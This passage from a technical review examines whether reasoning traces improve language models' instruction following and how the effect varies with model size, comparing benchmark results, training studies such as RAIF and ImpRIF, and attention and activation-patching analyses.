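| Llama-Nemotron 49B | IFEval | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron 253B | IFEval | +3.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | IFEval | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Multi-IF | −0.6 | +2.3 |

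Before the later training, thinking made no difference to the smallest Llama-Nemotron model (8B) and added 3.8 points to the score of the largest (253B), which is consistent with the claim that it helps only large models. After that training, thinking helped neither model. The 253B model's score had risen by 10.1 points with thinking off and only 5.7 with it on, so the benefit disappeared.

This is the best support for the claim in any developer's scores, but it is fragile. The 49B model lost 1.1 points at the same stage, so the effect didn't rise steadily with size. Without thinking, the 253B model also followed instructions less well than the ordinary 405B Llama it came from, scoring 79.4% against 89.2%. NVIDIA notes that training on reasoning lowered the 49B model's IFEval scores too. Thinking may therefore have helped the 253B model recover an ability that the earlier training had damaged.

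Qwen3-32B moved in the opposite direction. After the third training stage, in which it practised following instructions mostly without a trace, it scored 78.4% in both modes. The last stage added 6.6 points with thinking on and 4.8 with it off. This suggests that the last stage more than made up for the lack of practice with thinking on, at least under Qwen's settings. Neither company isolated the effect of the instruction-following rewards from the rest of the later training, which also rewarded general helpfulness.

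Removing test questions from the training data doesn't solve this problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes a program that removes documents if they share a long enough sequence of words with a benchmark question. A filter like this can catch a copied IFEval prompt, but not a new prompt that asks for a poem without commas. A model could then learn to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint, in one mode or both, without learning to follow unfamiliar ones. Tülu 3 scores far lower on IFBench than on IFEval, which suggests how much worse a model can be at following unfamiliar constraints.

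### What developers choose to publish

Qwen's worst result for thinking appears outside its main tables, in a comparison of training stages. On LengthCtrl, an internal set of creative-writing tasks with a target length, Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with thinking off and 73.5 with it on. This 13.8-point loss is far larger than the model's 1.8-point gain from thinking on IFEval, and the last training stage barely reduced the loss.

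That seems to conflict with Senthil Kumar's finding that thinking helps with word counts, but the scoring may explain the difference. IFEval sets a minimum or a maximum, so a 600-word story passes if the prompt asks for at least 300 words. LengthCtrl scores how far the story is from its target, so the same story would do badly if the target were 300. Thinking could make a model more likely to meet a minimum but worse at hitting an exact length. Qwen reports LengthCtrl for only one model size, so we can't tell whether thinking lowers small models' scores more.

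Developers can also present scores in ways that hide losses. Qwen puts scores with and without thinking in separate tables, each with different competing models, so readers have to subtract one score from the other to find the effect of thinking. Hugging Face's announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), describes "substantial improvements across most benchmarks" from thinking and gives examples from mathematics, code and science. The discussion doesn't mention that the instruction-following score fell by 5.5 points, although the model's documentation page lists both scores.

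SmolLM3's training may explain that loss. Hugging Face found few existing datasets with reasoning traces for some kinds of request, so it had Qwen3-32B generate the traces. For the final training on preferences, it used an existing Tülu 3 dataset for answers without thinking. For answers with thinking, it used Qwen3-32B's answers as good examples and Qwen3-0.6B's as bad ones. The larger model's answers are probably better on average, but they don't necessarily meet more constraints. The model may therefore have learned less about following instructions with thinking on, though Hugging Face didn't test that explanation.

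Developers choose which scores to publish, which probably biases the table towards models that do reasonably well both with and without thinking. If thinking badly damages a model's instruction following, the developer can train the model further, as NVIDIA did, or leave out the comparison. The published effects are therefore better evidence of what developers can achieve at a given size than of what thinking does by itself.

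### More effort instead of on or off

The effort settings of newer models could allow a better test, by showing whether the benefit of thinking grows with effort and whether it stops growing sooner in a small model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) comes close to such a test. The company ran two models on IFBench at effort settings from minimal to extra high. Inkling has 975 billion parameters (41 billion active per token), and Inkling-Small has 276 billion (12 billion active).

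The company concludes that Inkling-Small is the more efficient of the two on IFBench. This doesn't mean that thinking helps it more. The comparison plots accuracy against an estimate of computation:

computation per task = 2 × active parameters × average number of generated tokens

If both models write 1,000 tokens, Inkling-Small uses about 24 trillion operations and Inkling about 82 trillion. The smaller model can therefore be more efficient even if the larger one gains more points from the same amount of thinking. Working out whether the effect of thinking depends on model size would require each model's scores at minimal and extra high effort, but the company published the results as curves, without a table.

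Even with those scores, differences in training would complicate the comparison. Thinking Machines Lab started Inkling-Small later, changed its training data and trained it partly on guidance from Inkling. Minimal effort may also include some thinking, so it isn't equivalent to turning thinking off. Inkling-Small also has 276 billion parameters, so it is small only compared with Inkling.

It remains unclear whether more effort keeps improving instruction following or levels off. Qwen found that the 235B Qwen3 model improved steadily when allowed to think for longer, but measured this on mathematics, coding and science. On RULER, a test of working with very long texts, all six Qwen3 models that Qwen tested scored 1.7 to 5.0 points lower with thinking on, with no clear trend by size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* suggests that thinking may interfere with retrieval tasks that need little reasoning.

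Too much reasoning effort can also lead a model to do more than the user asked. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, describes asking that model, at its default effort setting of extra high, to draw a circle. Its trace included a reminder to keep to the request, followed by plans for guide lines, tick marks and moving parts. After several minutes, the model produced an elaborate animation that was "entirely not what I had asked for."

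This is one person's experience with one model, and it includes no score to compare with one at lower effort. The software's default limit was 8,192 tokens for the whole exchange, and Willison found that the model sometimes used all of them on thinking. A benchmark with a similar limit would count such a response as a failure to follow instructions, and raising the effort setting would make these failures more common.

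The GPT-5.6 family would suit a fuller test because, as Raschka notes, it comes in three sizes. Running every combination of size and effort on IFBench would require at most 18 sets of scores. These would show whether the larger models keep improving as effort increases after the smallest one has stopped, which a single comparison between thinking on and off can't show.

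## Training models to think about instructions

A small model that gains nothing from thinking may be too small to benefit, or it may never have learned to think usefully about instructions. Training experiments can help distinguish these explanations, because enough practice of the right kind should produce a benefit if the model only lacked practice, but should change little if the model is too small.

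At around 8 billion parameters, a lack of training seems to be what keeps models from benefiting from thinking. It is less clear whether larger models learn to benefit more, because most of the experiments measure the effects of training and thinking together, and their results show different trends with model size.

### An 8B model that learned to think

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking LLMs*, taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct to think before answering ordinary requests. Their method, Thought Preference Optimization, needs no examples of good thoughts. Each round of training has four steps:

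1. The model receives 5,000 new instructions, with a prompt to write its thoughts before its response, and produces eight outputs for each instruction.
2. A program removes the thoughts and passes only the responses to a judge model, which scores them.
3. The outputs with the best and worst responses form a pair, with their thoughts put back.
4. Training makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one, and the updated model starts the next round.

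Because the judge receives the responses without the thoughts, a thought gets credit only if a good response follows it. Judges also tend to give long responses higher scores, so Wu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length.

A second copy of the model served as a control. It was trained with the same judge, instructions and method, but answered directly, without thinking first. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, which measure how often a GPT-4 model judges a response better than a reference response. One thought prompt left the content of the thoughts open, and the other asked for a draft response and an evaluation of it.

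| Training rounds | Direct answers | Open thoughts | Draft and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 37.6 | 32.8 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Before training, thinking lowered the win rate by about 8 points, similar to the losses other ordinary models show when only prompted to think. Thinking still lowered the win rate after one round of training, but from the second round on, the model that thought had the higher win rate.

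Without the control, thinking would look far more powerful than it is. The best thinking model scored 27.6 points more than the original model did with direct answers, but most of that gain did not require thoughts:

27.6 points in total = 23.5 from training without thoughts + 4.1 from learning to think

The 4.1-point advantage is the gap between each model's best results, which came in round 3 for thinking and round 4 for direct answers. When both models are compared at the same round, thinking led by 7.3 points in round 3 and 2.4 in round 4, so the size of the advantage depends on when training stops. Its direction is more reliable, since thinking was also ahead in rounds 3 and 4 when Wu and colleagues used a different set of instructions, with either of two judges. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, thinking went from 6.5 points behind before training to 4.3 ahead after it.

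This is good evidence that an 8B model can learn to benefit from thinking. It is weaker evidence about following constraints, because AlpacaEval measures which response a judge prefers, and a lively advertisement could win even if it exceeds a word limit. The experiment also can't show whether the benefit depends on model size, since every model in it has 8 billion parameters. The trained model beat Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.4, but the larger model didn't receive the same training.

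What the model practised also mattered. Thinking helped with marketing, health and translation, which people don't usually regard as reasoning tasks. But only 2.2% of the training instructions were about mathematics, and the model got worse at it. The original model solved 69.7% of the GSM8K problems when told to give only the number. A copy trained to answer directly solved 51.3%, and the copies trained to think did worse still.

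### Rewards for each constraint

Qin and colleagues trained models on constraints themselves. Their method, RAIF, uses reinforcement learning on about 13,000 generated instructions and a similar number of mathematics problems. The model writes several outputs for each instruction, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The reward has two parts:

- **Format.** An output earns +1 if it marks off its reasoning and its answer correctly, and −1 otherwise.
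- **Constraints.** An answer earns +2 if it meets every constraint and −2 if it meets none. In between, the reward rises with the number it meets.

A program checks countable constraints such as word limits. Another language model gives a yes-or-no verdict on constraints such as tone.

To avoid rewarding shallow reasoning, Qin and colleagues also had the model answer each instruction after an empty reasoning trace, and used those answers to filter the training data. Their formula drops an instruction only when the best answer with thinking scores below the worst answer without it. This does not guarantee, as they claim, that every trace the filter keeps improves instruction following. For example, if the answers with thinking score 0.5 and 1, and those without score 0.5 and 2, the instruction stays in even though direct answers did better on average.

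The filter still seems to help. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.9 on seven instruction-following benchmarks with neither the filter nor imitation of a stronger model's outputs, 71.2 with the filter alone, and 73.4 with both.

The table gives the averages for all six models. Three of them wrote reasoning traces by default, so their scores before training were measured with thinking.

| Model | Before training | After RAIF | Gain |
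|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.61 | 62.35 | +11.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.58 | 73.44 | +0.85 |
| Ministral-8B | 68.58 | 68.68 | +0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 39.03 | 49.58 | +10.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 7B | 65.73 | 66.35 | +0.62 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.43 | 48.60 | +5.17 |

These results look like the reverse of the claim. Every 1.5B model gained at least 5 points, and no larger model gained even one. The smaller models' greater room to improve doesn't account for the difference, since Qwen2.5-1.5B closed 24% of the distance to a perfect score and the 7B model closed 3%. Qin and colleagues suggest that 13,000 instructions may be too few for larger models.

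However, these gains can't be attributed to thinking, because none of the main experiments includes a control like Wu and colleagues', in which a model is trained with the same rewards to answer directly. The 1.5B model may have had more to learn about following instructions, with or without thinking.

The closest thing to a control is a version trained only to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Imitation alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 9.06 points, most of the 11.74 it gained from RAIF, and lowered the 7B model's by 0.21. The comparison isn't clean, because it is unclear whether these models generated reasoning before answering the test questions. Qin and colleagues describe imitation as copying a stronger model's reasoning patterns, but they list no reasoning tokens for it in their figures on computation.

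RAIF also did poorly on IFEval, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell slightly after RAIF, from 45.3 to 44.9, whereas imitation raised it to 65.6. The 7B model's score fell from 72.8 to 70.1. The small model's large average gain came entirely from the other six benchmarks.

On IFBench's unfamiliar constraints, small models no longer clearly gained more than larger ones. Qwen2.5 gained 2.1 points at 1.5B and 1.3 at 7B, while the DeepSeek-R1 distillations gained 2.5 points at 1.5B and 6.3 at 7B. The 7B distilled model had gained almost nothing on the seven main benchmarks, so even within one pair of models, which size gained more depended on the test.

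### Instructions that must be worked out

In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on instructions whose constraints are partly hidden, and the larger models gained more. In one example, the number of sentences must be within one of the number of Jupiter's Galilean moons, so the model has to recall that there are four and write three to five sentences.

Each constraint comes with a graph of the facts, sums and conditions needed to work it out, and with code that checks the answer. The models first learned from 8,748 worked examples whose reasoning traces follow these graphs. Reinforcement learning on another 11,167 instructions then rewarded them for meeting constraints and for beating a stronger model's answer. A judge also compared each trace with the graph, so the reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

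The table shows the average gain in points over the original Qwen3 models, across eight scores from five outside benchmarks. Yang and colleagues report the bottom row, and the other two rows are calculated from their published scores.

| Training | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | +5.3 | +6.5 | +8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | +1.1 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Both | +7.3 | +9.3 | +9.9 |

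The trend holds for the average but not for every benchmark. On ComplexBench, the full training raised scores by 3.9, 1.9 and 3.2 points.

The original Qwen3 models were already thinking before they answered in these tests, so the gains reflect more practice and a different way of thinking. They don't measure whether thinking works better than answering directly. The version called "Original Thinking" appears to be ordinary thinking without the graph, since its printed example contains a long reasoning trace, although Yang and colleagues describe it as giving direct answers without explicit reasoning. It therefore doesn't appear to provide the missing direct-answer control.

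That version still allows a narrower comparison, because Yang and colleagues trained models on the same 7,777 instructions with either ordinary or graph-guided traces. Across the same eight scores, models trained on graph-guided traces averaged 3.6 points higher at 4B, 2.9 at 8B and 2.8 at 32B. Better-organized thinking helped the smallest model at least as much as the largest, so the larger gains in larger models probably came from another part of the training.

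Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler template, in which the model restates the problem, analyses the constraints, makes a plan and checks the result. Because it did not help the 4B model, they suggest that it may add noise in smaller models. Their scores support this only on their own test set. On the outside benchmarks, the template raised all eight of the 4B model's scores, by an average of 2.1 points, while the larger models gained about one point.

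In *ImpRIF*, the choice of starting model affected the gains more than model size did. The full training raised an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by about 17 points, compared with 9.3 for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 for Qwen3-32B. The distilled model had started far behind, so it had much more room to improve. RAIF's results fit this explanation, since its weakest models mostly gained the most. The two studies also barely overlap in model size, since RAIF compares 1.5B models with 7B to 8B models and *ImpRIF* starts at 4B.

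### When the practice is in mathematics

Developers often train models to reason on mathematics. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects instruction following. Their benchmark, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level. Each problem comes with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas.

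The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each of the 23 tested reasoning models met every constraint, whether or not it solved the problem.

| Family | Up to 4B | 7B to 14B | 32B and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 27.86<br>1.7B: 30.24<br>4B: 44.05 | 8B: 37.86<br>14B: 50.71 | 32B: 43.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations (Qwen) | 1.5B: 17.14 | 7B: 26.43<br>14B: 39.28 | 32B: 42.62 |
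| DeepSeek-R1 distillations (Llama) | | 8B: 22.14 | 70B: 41.43 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | | 7B: 13.57 | 32B: 15.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B: 7.62 | 7B: 9.05 | |
| Other models | L1-Exact 1.5B: 19.76<br>L1-Max 1.5B: 19.76<br>DeepScaleR 1.5B: 14.52<br>SimpleRL-Zoo 1.5B: 9.05 | | QwQ 32B: 40.24<br>OlympicCoder 32B: 35.95<br>s1 32B: 20.95 |

Larger models generally do better, with averages of 21%, 28% and 34% for the three size groups. But the 32B models alone range from 15% to 44%, so training seems to matter more than size. In Qwen3, the 4B model met every constraint on one more prompt than the 32B model did, and the 14B model beat both.

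These scores can't test the claim about size by themselves, because Fu and colleagues did not run the models with thinking off.

Size was more clearly related to how well the models solved problems under constraints. When constraints were added, the share of problems solved fell by 9 to 11 percentage points in the three smallest Qwen3 models and by 3 to 7 points in the three largest. This suggests that larger models can more easily handle a problem and its constraints together, though it doesn't show that thinking is the reason.

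Fu and colleagues then trained four models using about 40,000 mathematics problems. Some models learned from traces generated by QwQ-32B, some from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and some from both. The table again shows the percentage of MathIF prompts for which each model met every constraint.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
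|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 |
| Traces | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 |
| Reinforcement learning with a format reward | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 |

Instruction-following scores fell in 15 of the 16 cases, while performance on mathematics usually improved. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on traces followed by reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 13.6 to 32.8 and halved the MathIF score.

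Learning from traces lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 8.1 points and the 1.5B model's by 2.1, but this is weak evidence that larger models lose more, because three of the four models started at 10% or below and had little room to fall. With 420 prompts, a difference between two scores of about 10% has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the individual losses could be chance. Only some of Qwen2.5-7B's losses are clearly larger than that.

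The format reward, a small bonus for separating reasoning from the answer, brought Qwen2.5-7B most of the way back to its original score. Part of the earlier loss may therefore have come from reasoning that ended up in the answer. Among the 23 models, those that don't separate reasoning from the answer also tended to score poorly.

RAIF's experiments complicate the conclusion that mathematics harms instruction following. When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on mathematics problems from the same collection, its average score with thinking across their seven benchmarks rose from 68.3 to 72.1. Training it only on complex instructions lowered the average to 64.8, and training it on an equal mix of the two raised it to 73.4.

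The starting models probably explain some of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues' model had already been trained to follow instructions, while Fu and colleagues seem to have started from models without that training. Also, the rise to 72.1 only returned the model to about its direct-answer score of 72.6. Training on mathematics may have taught it to produce a proper trace and a separate answer, which would remove the damage from prompting without making the model better at following constraints.

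### The same training at five sizes

The best way to test how model size affects trained thinking is to repeat Wu and colleagues' control at several sizes. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, came close. They had Qwen3-235B answer each training question twice, with thinking on and with it off. They then trained two copies of each Qwen2.5 base model at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, one on the direct answers and the other on the answers with thinking traces.

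The two copies were trained on the same questions with the same teacher, so the gap between their scores shows the effect of learning to think. One version of the experiment used 1.3 million general questions, and another used 300,000 mathematics questions.

Boizard and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes more valuable as models grow. Only one of their 12 benchmarks, IFEval, tests instruction following. They mostly report its results as part of a group of general open-ended tasks that includes SQuAD and CoQA, which ask questions about a passage, so a gain for the group could come largely from reading comprehension. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, lists IFEval among the tasks with the largest gains, but the paper shows IFEval results by model size only in graphs.

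The effect of size on the open-ended group depended on what the models had practised:

- **General questions.** Learning to think helped small models as well as large ones. The 3B model that thought came close to the 14B model that answered directly, or matched it.
- **Mathematics questions.** Learning to think helped only the 14B model.

The second result fits the claim, since the large model improved and the small ones did not. But this happened only when the models were trained on a different subject from the one they were tested on. A larger model may be better at applying a way of thinking learned from mathematics to other tasks, while a small one may need training closer to the task. This could help explain why people expect a size threshold, since so much reasoning training uses mathematics.

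Some evidence also suggests that the smallest models may lack the capacity to retain both general and mathematical training. When Boizard and colleagues gave models that had learned from general questions further training in mathematics, those below 1.5B parameters began to lose what they had learned before, and the 0.5B model got worse overall.

The IFEval results are weaker evidence than this study design could have produced, because Boizard and colleagues did not use the benchmark's checking program. Instead, they asked a language model to judge whether each answer met the requirements, and told it in the prompt that it would see only the end of the answer. If the answer was long, the judge could not have found a forbidden comma in the opening paragraph or checked the total number of words. They report a typical judging error of about one point across all the benchmarks, but on most of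 the others the judge only had to compare a final answer with the correct one.

Boizard and colleagues also consider computation in judging whether thinking is "more valuable." Thinking can raise a small model's score and still be a poor use of computation if a larger model that answers directly does better with the same amount. A later version of the paper, retitled *Scale or Reason?*, concludes that thinking is worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks and only from about 7B parameters upwards. Smaller models produced especially long traces when they failed, so much of the extra computation went into wrong answers.

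## Why thinking helps with some instructions and breaks others

Training affects whether a model benefits from thinking, but it doesn't explain why thinking can make the same model better at meeting word counts but worse at avoiding commas. Researchers have suggested that thinking may draw attention away from the constraint, put too much text between the request and the answer, or produce a plan that the answer doesn't follow. They have also suggested that small models may reason less well about constraints or fail to stop thinking. Only the two explanations about small models clearly predict that thinking will help large models more than small ones, and the evidence for both comes mostly from mathematics and science problems.

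### Attention to the constraint

A transformer draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before the model picks its next token, each layer gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Tokens with higher weights contribute more to that layer's output.

Li and colleagues used these weights to test whether reasoning distracts a model from its constraints. They had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that state a constraint, and then measured the average weight on those tokens:

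constraint attention = (1/|C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over every token j in C

Here C is the set of constraint tokens in the prompt, |C| is their number, and aⱼ is the weight on token j. (A layer has several sets of weights, called heads, and aⱼ is the average over them.) Each model answered every prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning, and Li and colleagues averaged constraint attention over the tokens of each answer:

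attention drop = average without reasoning − average with reasoning

The drop was usually positive, meaning that the model gave the constraint less weight after reasoning. On average, the drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when reasoning improved it, especially in the early and middle layers. Li and colleagues plot the drop layer by layer for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B but do not summarize it as a single number.

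Much of the drop in constraint attention could be dilution. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over all previous tokens. Halfway through a 200-token answer to a 100-token prompt, there are 200 such tokens, and each gets 0.5% of the weight. With a 200-token reasoning trace before the answer, there are 400, and each gets 0.25%. Constraint attention has halved, even though the model still weights every token equally. The measure also counts only tokens in the prompt. If the trace repeats "no commas" and the answer attends to that copy, the measure falls even though the model is still attending to the rule.

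The comparison between good and bad outcomes is more informative, because dilution affects both. Longer traces in the bad cases could still explain the difference, but trace length barely correlated with the effect of reasoning in either model. The evidence is still correlational, and a model might attend less to the constraint because it has already started to depart from the instruction.

Changing attention directly gives better evidence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) warns that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of what a model remembers, but reports that artificially raising attention to an instruction made models follow it more often and also made them echo it in their output. So attention to an instruction can affect compliance, though the experiment didn't test whether thinking reduces compliance in this way. In *LsrIF* (2026), models attended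 more to constraint tokens after training on logically structured instructions. This fits the same account, but the extra attention could be a by-product of training.

*On the Paradoxical Interference* (2026) found that attention to the constraint was higher in failed cases than in successful ones. Failure there appears to mean getting the underlying task wrong, not breaking the constraint, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. It suggests that a model can focus on a constraint at the expense of the task.

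None of this shows that small models are more easily distracted than large ones. The attention plots cover only 1B and 1.5B models. With step-by-step prompting, the 1B and 70B Llama models both lost 8.3 points on IFEval, so if distraction caused those losses, it affected the large model too.

### Distance between the request and the answer

A long trace also puts more text between the request and the answer. Fu and colleagues sorted the MathIF answers of three models, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, into six groups by trace length. In all three models, compliance fell as traces grew longer. But reasoning models tend to write more on harder problems, and the 23 models in the study followed constraints less often on the harder problem sets. Difficulty could therefore have caused both the long traces and the failures.

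To vary the length of thinking directly, researchers added the word "Wait" each time a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about to end its trace. As the number of forced continuations rose from two to eight, the share of single constraints the model met fell steadily. This is causal evidence that prolonging thinking can harm compliance, but it comes from one small model and 90 school mathematics problems. Adding "Wait" also prompts the model to reconsider what it has just written, so the effect may not come only from the greater distance between the instruction and the answer.

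They also varied the limit on how much the same model could write during reinforcement learning on mathematics. A response over the limit earned no reward, so a low limit favoured short traces. The table shows the results in percent.

| Response limit in training | Prompts with every constraint met | Single constraints met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.14 | 36.62 | 36.13 |
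| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 39.88 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 | 16.43 | 36.75 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 | 16.91 | 35.87 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 | 14.29 | 34.13 | 39.82 |

Models trained with longer limits were generally better at mathematics and worse at following instructions. The difference between the shortest and longest limits is 20 of 420 prompts, or 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.6, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The smaller differences between intermediate limits could easily be noise, and a trend this unclear needs to be tested with more than one training run per limit.

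If distance is the problem, restating the constraint just before the answer should help. Fu and colleagues added "Wait" at the end of the trace, followed by the original constraint:

| Model | Prompts with every constraint met | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 1.5B | 17.14 → 21.66 | 31.67 → 22.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 → 59.29 | 70.00 → 63.81 |

A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, met barely more single constraints (33.1%, up from 32.3%) and solved far fewer problems (30.0%, down from 51.9%).

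The reminder helped the 32B model most, adding 15.5 points compared with 4.5 for the 1.5B model. Large models may therefore also lose track of constraints while thinking, or they may just benefit from repetition. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the reminder both moved the constraint closer and repeated it. The three models were also trained differently, so the larger gain at 32B may not be due to size.

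Distance should matter most for constraints that apply at the end of an answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found this pattern in large models solving school mathematics problems while following a formatting rule. Compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 17 points in o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1. Compliance with bans on commas and particular words stayed at or near 100%.

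That study didn't turn thinking on and off, but it shows which failures distance doesn't explain. In Senthil Kumar's experiment, thinking made Qwen3 worse at both closing phrases and comma bans. Distance could explain the decline on closing phrases. If it hardly affects comma bans, the decline there must have another cause, probably in part that the answers were longer.

### Traces that discuss the rule and answers that break it

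A model might also think about a constraint and still not meet it. To measure whether a trace dealt with a constraint, Senthil Kumar cut each Qwen3 trace into overlapping passages. A model trained to rank search results scored each passage's relevance to the constraint, and the highest score counted as the trace's relevance. The scores have no natural unit, but in 49 of 50 checks, a trace scored higher against its own constraint than against one from another prompt.

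The correlations below show how well relevance predicted whether the answer met the constraint.

| Type of constraint | Average relevance | Correlation with meeting the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Planning | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Even for neutral constraints, relevance accounts for only about 2% of the variation in results. For planning constraints, where thinking helps most, relevance accounts for almost none. The 39 planning cases in which thinking turned a pass into a failure had the traces with the most relevant passages. They averaged 2.82, compared with 1.28 for the 73 cases in which thinking turned a failure into a pass.

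Senthil Kumar calls this an execution gap, meaning that the trace contains the rule but the answer doesn't carry it out. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. Its trace included a plan for at least 150 words in each. The answer had 247 words but ended with a note giving the word count as 300.

A second example shows that the plan itself can be wrong. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form in which the letter "i" appeared fewer than six times. In its trace, the model checked the planned headings one by one, concluded that "Teamwork" contains an "i" and "Reliability" does not, and counted five in total. The finished form contained 69. Senthil Kumar counts this as an execution gap too, but the model could not have succeeded by following its plan, because its count was wrong and left out most of the text.

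The relevance score can't distinguish between these failures. It measures whether a passage is about the constraint, so a wrong count can score as high as a correct one. The superficial reasoning that Qin and colleagues describe, in which the model restates the request without working anything out, can score just as high. The high relevance in the 39 harmed cases may also only reflect that models write more about constraints that are difficult for them.

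The result for precision constraints also depends on the measure. A simpler method, which compares the general meaning of the passage with that of the constraint, gave a correlation of about 0.21 instead of −0.05. The near-zero result for planning constraints is therefore more reliable than any conclusion about precision.

Other evidence also suggests that a trace can look careful without being reliable. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Models trained to think corrected themselves, tested alternatives and expressed doubt much more often than ordinary models. But among the language models, accuracy was 13.9 points lower when a trace expressed doubt and only 1 point higher when it tested alternatives.

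Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs of a correct answer, but training models to think hardly increased it. Its link to correctness is probably inflated, because GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labelling and could have judged confidence partly by whether the model was right. The tests also involved reasoning and knowledge, not constraints on the form of an answer.

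It is unclear whether larger models carry out their plans better. The correlation for neutral constraints stayed between 0.10 and 0.18 in all five Qwen3 models, which makes a strong trend with size unlikely. Both printed examples come from the two smallest models, and Senthil Kumar does not present them as an estimate of how often such failures occur.

### Copying internal values between modes

Senthil Kumar then looked for the causes of individual flips with a technique called activation patching. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another, to see whether they change the outcome. It works like this:

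1. Take a constraint that the model meets in one mode and breaks in the other.
2. Run the prompt in the mode that passed and save the internal values.
3. Run it in the mode that failed, but replace the values from one part of one layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model write its whole response, and check whether the answer now meets the constraint.

Senthil Kumar repeated this for every layer of the four Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B. For planning constraints, the saved values came from the run with thinking on, and for precision constraints, from the run with thinking off. Of the 156 precision flips, 52% were restored by at least one patch, compared with 31% of the 59 planning flips. The average success rate over all patches was also higher for precision flips, by 8 percentage points at 1.7B, 18 at both 4B and 8B, and 30 at 14B.

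The patches change only how the model processes the prompt, before it writes any trace. Senthil Kumar therefore takes the results to suggest that precision flips depend more on how the model represents the prompt, while planning flips depend more on work done in the trace, which such a patch can't supply. That would fit the idea that thinking gives the model a workspace for counting and coordination.

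But the patches may not have transferred any information about the mode. In a model like Qwen3, the values at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The inputs for the two modes are identical until thinking-off mode adds its empty trace, and the patches cover only that identical part. The saved values should therefore equal the ones they replaced, apart from tiny rounding differences.

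The results fit this objection. Success rates differed by at most 1.2 points between the two kinds of layer component, and the gap between precision and planning flips was roughly the same at every depth in the network. When any patch restored a flip, more than three quarters of the patches for that flip worked. One would expect this pattern if repeating the calculation changed the result and the location of the patch hardly mattered. Rounding can change which token is most probable, and everything after that token may then differ. Differences in settings between the original runs and the repeats could have the same effect.

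Repeating the failed runs without a patch would show whether the patch was what reversed the flips. If about half of the precision flips disappeared anyway, the 52% would reflect how unstable those results are rather than where the model stores information. It would also mean that thinking did not cause many of the flips. A result that depends on one stray comma is probably less stable than one that depends on 50 missing words, which could explain why precision flips were easier to undo.

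The increase from 8 to 30 points is also weak evidence about the effect of size, because the 59 planning flips average only about 15 per model and the experiment left out the 32B model, where the Qwen3 trend reverses. Even if the patches worked as intended, they could not show what happens during thinking.

### How larger models use constraints

*Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared the reasoning of large and small models on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. It tested Qwen3 at 8B and 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20B and 120B. The larger model scored higher in both families, by 6.4 points in Qwen3 and 7.4 in GPT-OSS.

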